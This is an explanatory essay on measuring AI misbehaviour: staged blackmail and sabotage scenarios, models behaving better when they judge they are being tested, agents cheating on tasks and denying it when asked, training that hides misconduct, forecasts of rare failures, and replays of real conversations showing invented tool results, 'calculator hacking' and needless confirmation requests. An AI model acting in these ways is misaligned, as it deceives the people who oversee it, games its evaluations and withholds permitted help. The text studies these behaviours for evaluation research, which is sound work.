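Kutasov and colleagues explain bad behaviour in staged scenarios by proposing that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what its pre-training data suggests an AI would do next. They found evidence for this in a scene about sabotaging cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The rate of bad behaviour was still quite high when the AI was named Claude, so the name explains only part of it.

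Even if the model is only acting out a story, its behaviour can still do harm, because a model connected to a real email account sends real emails. The scenario also doesn't force the model to behave this way. In one reply that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model lists five options and chooses to comply because the company's leadership had approved the decision.

The blackmail scene also exposed a more general weakness in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the training conversations, the model improved faster on the staged scenes, even though the conversations never required it to use the tools. An unrealistic test can therefore reveal a real gap in training, but it is a poor guide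 to how often that gap will matter.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may choose differently when it detects a test, whereas a carry cascade is equally hard either way. In part of the Anthropic study, Lynch and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real or a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test.

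The figures suggest, but don't quite prove, that models behave better when they think someone is watching, which would mean staged tests underestimate the danger. The researchers recorded what the model wrote but didn't control what it believed. A model already inclined to refuse might be more likely to call the scene a test, and its stated reasoning may not reflect whatever drives its actions. To test whether the belief changes behavior, an experiment would have to vary the evidence that the scene is staged while keeping the dilemma the same.

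Still, the gap is large enough to make comparisons between models treacherous. Suppose two models both blackmail at exactly these rates, but one recognises the test in 10% of runs and the other in 90%. Their overall rates would be:

0.1 × 6.5% + 0.9 × 55.1% ≈ 50%

0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 11%

The second model looks more than four times as safe, but the two would behave identically in any situation they both classified as real.

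In the four Bloom tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that they were being evaluated or that something about the scene was off. Bloom's judge counts only what a model volunteers, so it would miss a model that recognises a test without saying so. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues expect test recognition to become a bigger problem if transcripts from tools like theirs end up in training data.

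Discarding the suspicious runs is a partial remedy. In 150 runs of the self-preference test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed those that scored 7 or more for an unrealistic scene, an invalid test or awareness of being tested, and the elicitation rate rose slightly. Recognition therefore made little difference in that test, at least when the model expressed it, but judging one's own work fairly is a much milder dilemma than blackmail. More realistic scenes also help, though a simulated tool never has the consequences of a real one.

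### From a staged rate to a rate in use

A staged test only estimates how likely a model is to misbehave in a few chosen situations. Even if the model took every scene for real, its score would not measure how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often each situation occurs. If agents met a certain temptation in one task out of 100,000 and gave in 4% of the time, there would be one incident per 2.5 million tasks, or about 400 a year in an industry that ran a billion tasks a year. For most staged scenes, nobody has a good estimate of how often the situation comes up.

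Small changes to a situation can also change the probability of misbehaviour enormously. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Depending on what they saw, the share that cheated ranged from almost none to almost all:

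| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No neighbour in a network of 256 agents had cheated | 2% |
| The record was empty, and passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance | 33% |
| An AI reviewer had rejected a cheat | 34% |
| A neighbour in the network had cheated | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat had been accepted | 94% |

These figures come from several experiments, so some differences between rows have more than one cause. But a claim such as "this model cheats 4% of the time" is incomplete without a description of the scenario.

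Models also try to cheat in tests that nobody designed to tempt them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where an agent might look up an existing solution online. Five models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to figures that 茄子 (2026) lists in *最新安全评估报告*. Most would not admit it when asked, so a scorer can't rely on a model's own account. These rates don't measure how often models cheat in actual use, since the tasks were difficult tests with strict rules. OpenAI's replay of real conversations gets closer to actual use because it starts from situations that users produced.

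A staged scene also usually starts just before the critical moment, whereas a real anomaly may come after thousands of uneventful steps. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, tested whether rarity itself changes a model's response. Three small models repeatedly called a tool that failed with a probability between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10,000. Mao expected explanations to get longer as failures became rarer, then collapse once failures were too rare to stand out. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations first got longer, peaking at an average of 28.4 words at a failure rate of 5%. They then fell to a plateau of 17 to 19 words at the three rarest rates instead of collapsing.

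This is weak evidence about vigilance. The main run produced no failures at those three rates, so a second experiment had to force them. Word count is a crude measure of attention, the rise appeared with only one of the five ways of asking for explanations, and the models had just 7 or 8 billion weights. It is still unknown whether a long routine makes a leading model less careful.

### What an improved score means

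Once a scene becomes well known, a developer will want its models to pass, and the simplest way is to train them on similar scenes. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, whose pre-training predated the publication of the original study. They measured its average rate of misconduct in three staged dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after different kinds of training:

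| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

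Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly identical scenarios helped surprisingly little. Examples that explained why the behaviour was right worked much better. The most efficient examples were conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas, even though they were the least like the test.

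The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Training on similar scenes reduced misconduct in the three dilemmas but not in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

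Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenes resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenes, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. The two models' blackmail rates were too similar to reveal this difference.

Text classifiers trained on HateCheck had the same problem, but it is more serious here because the staged scene may be the only warning a developer gets. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call training directly on the scene risky, since doing so makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of good results from the wrong rule. A game-playing agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin,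 which becomes apparent only when the coin is moved.

Testing whether an improvement generalises across staged scenarios means changing the role, the goal, the pressure and the available actions together, and keeping whole families of scenes out of training. An improvement is more convincing if it also appears in those held-out scenes, if the developer discloses what the model trained on, and if the model hasn't simply become better at recognising tests. The evidence for training on principles meets part of this standard, but Anthropic ran the audits itself, and the experiments mostly used its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the original dilemmas doesn't guarantee the same result on others.

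## From small tests to millions of real conversations

A failure that never occurs in testing can become a regular event once a model is in use, simply because people use it so often. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the probability p that a prompt triggers a failure is one in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, and someone who uses the model 10,000 times has a 1% chance of seeing it. In a million uses, the chance is about 63%. A company that handles a billion uses should expect about 1,000 failures.

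Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluation, which uses thousands of examples, with deployment, where a model may process billions of queries a day. A developer can try to close this gap by extrapolating from a small test or by testing the new model on a large sample of real conversations.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, the failure count doesn't show whether it will refuse the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same prompts by estimating each one's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will produce a harmful response to it on a given attempt. The model may refuse two prompts in the test, but if one would succeed once in a billion attempts and the other once in a thousand, the second is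 a warning that failures may appear when the model handles many more requests.

Their forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out S(ψ), the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, find where the line reaches a share of 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

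The score stretches the range from 0 to 1 into an unlimited scale, so the line can never forecast a probability above 1. On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
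| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

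### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, the unwanted behaviour was giving out dangerous chemical or biological information. For each of 19 questions, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not gone through post-training. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolated from that.

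| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The bell curve often underestimated the true value, which is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a model look safer than it is.

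If 72% of the errors were below one power of ten and the average was 1.67 powers of ten, the remaining 28% must have averaged at least 3.4, a factor of about 2,500. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is among that 28%.

The worst prompt isn't the only source of risk. If people send n prompts once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

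This formula gives the probability of at least one failure when each prompt has its own probability of causing one. Jones and colleagues found that the overall probability can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. They used 1,000 prompts to forecast it for as many as 500,000, and their forecasts were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.5 for forecasts using the bell curve.

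To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This understates the risk, because harmful answers can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, no test prompt produced the term more than half the time, but a prompt in the larger set did. The method forecast this in 75% of those cases.

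The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Its average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. On a measure that combined the answers to ten questions, the bell curve did about as well.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. Grok-3 reworded each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

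The study then used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than extrapolating to a set a hundred times larger, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so both sets contained rewordings of the same queries.

### What happens when the test set lacks a kind of prompt

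Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. They hope developers can meet this condition by taking test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Once either happens, the fitted line describes the earlier prompts rather than the ones the model now receives.

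A forecast can fail even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose that in the invented example, one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model misbehave half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompts. If it contains none, the line would still forecast a worst case of about 1 in 60 among 100,000 prompts, but about ten of those prompts would have a 1 in 2 chance of making the model misbehave.

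In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested forecasts on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

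They also explain why the method tends to overestimate when nothing is missing from the test set. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as if about one prompt in 1,000 would reach it. The true share varies from sample to sample, and on a logarithmic scale it is usually smaller. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too fast. This is consistent with the original study, in which only 34% of the main forecasts were too low. A different rule for placing the points can remove the bias, but it can't correct for kinds of prompts missing from the test set.

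Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its risk easier to forecast, instead of improving the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They only allow adjustments that lower an input's risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for low risk did. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. This kind of training can only learn from rare inputs that someone has already collected.

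Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of a major chatbot. The larger sets in the original study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, because measuring the true answer for billions of prompts would cost too much.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Prompts written for a test may differ from what users send, so OpenAI tests new models on past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure, which OpenAI published in June 2026:

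1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything after each message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model label each reply for known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, label the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

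The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Another 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 after its release, which the researchers used mainly to check the forecasts. They removed identifying information and only used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly, so the sample doesn't cover all of OpenAI's traffic.

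Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional tests.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
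| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

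The forecasts were usually right about whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right for 7. Only 4 of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, and the replay was right for all 4. When Williams and colleagues included misaligned actions, such as lying about tools, the replay was right for 84% of the larger changes.

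A much simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the replay beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers care most about large changes, but before a release they don't know which rates will change that much.

The GPT-5.4 test was fairly strict. The researchers registered forecasts before the release. They later improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts, but they fixed the new ones before looking at the outcomes. The results for the earlier releases are retrospective.

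#### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. Their audit later detected it in a replay for GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have used the method to catch it before the release. The audit had an advantage over a targeted test because no tester had to think of calculator hacking first. But this is one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

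The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour. The replay predicted it would become rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4, using the same model to generate new responses. Because the requests and the model were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the replay software and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed the mismatch.

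Tools remain difficult to simulate, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems is risky. In a separate experiment on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, another language model simulated the tools. When it had only basic information, a judge model mistook the resulting sessions for real ones 11.6% of the time. When it also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only connections to other services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what would be expected if the judge were guessing.

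#### Behaviours too rare to appear

OpenAI doesn't expect the replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The samples from the older models had about that many conversations, so such a behaviour would appear in them about once. Williams and colleagues also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one.

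New kinds of misbehaviour have to be even more common to be detected. The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. If the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times, as the researchers assume, it rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

### Two partial views of the same risk

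| | Forecast from the highest scores | Replay of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Written by a model to elicit a chosen behaviour | Random sample of real use |
| Measurement | How close each prompt comes to failure | Whether one reply per conversation fails |
| Behaviours covered | Only those named in advance | Known kinds, plus new ones that the audit finds |
| Rare failures | Can forecast failures that never occurred in the test | Can't measure those too rare for the sample |

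A forecast that a prompt will succeed among 90,000 attempts to misuse a model doesn't show how often people make such attempts. The replay reflects how often users make various requests, but it records a near miss the same way as a perfectly safe reply.

The methods could be combined by estimating elicitation probabilities for replayed conversations and extrapolating from the highest ones. Neither study tried this. It would require many replies per conversation or an estimate that takes less compute, such as importance sampling, and researchers would have to choose the behaviour in advance. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. They point out that old conversations may still not reveal dangers that come from a new model's new abilities.

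Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI data. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat's conversations come from ChatGPT, so they may be less useful for predicting how other companies' models behave.

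### Reliability for one user's mix of tasks

A failure rate for all of ChatGPT may not apply to any particular user. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the reference distribution should be the user's operational profile, a software engineering term for the tasks someone brings to a system and how often each comes up. Two people can use the same model and get very different failure rates, just as the invoice reader failed far more often for the wholesaler with many credit notes.

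Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second should expect about 87% accuracy. With the proportions reversed, the figure is about 59%. These mixes are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

The profile also has to include how people word their requests. Zhao cites another study in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. To know how this affects users, a tester would have to find out which formats they use.

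Testing to find faults is different from testing to decide whether a system is good enough to use. CheckList and most other targeted tests look for faults, so they deliberately favour difficult cases, and the number of faults they find is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao illustrates this with a 1984 study of IBM software, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

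Zhao also warns against treating related uses as independent, which the formula for the chance of at least one failure does. Suppose 1,000 customers each send their own prompt 1,000 times, and one prompt in a million always fails while the rest never do. The average failure rate is still one in a million. But because there are only 1,000 different prompts, the chance of any failure in these million uses is about 0.1%, rather than the 63% the formula gives.

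Zhao recommends that anyone deciding whether to use a system state who the users are, what the task is, what counts as a failure and how much evidence is enough. In one hypothetical case, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. Tests give an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company shouldn't accept the model yet. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, and more tests could show that. The company would also have to reassess the model if the software, the customers or the scoring changed.

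Zhao presents this as a research programme and hasn't tested it as a whole. Its hardest requirement is a good record of what each group of users asks, which may be impossible to get for small groups or where privacy rules limit the data. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against attackers, who can keep choosing the inputs that cause failures.
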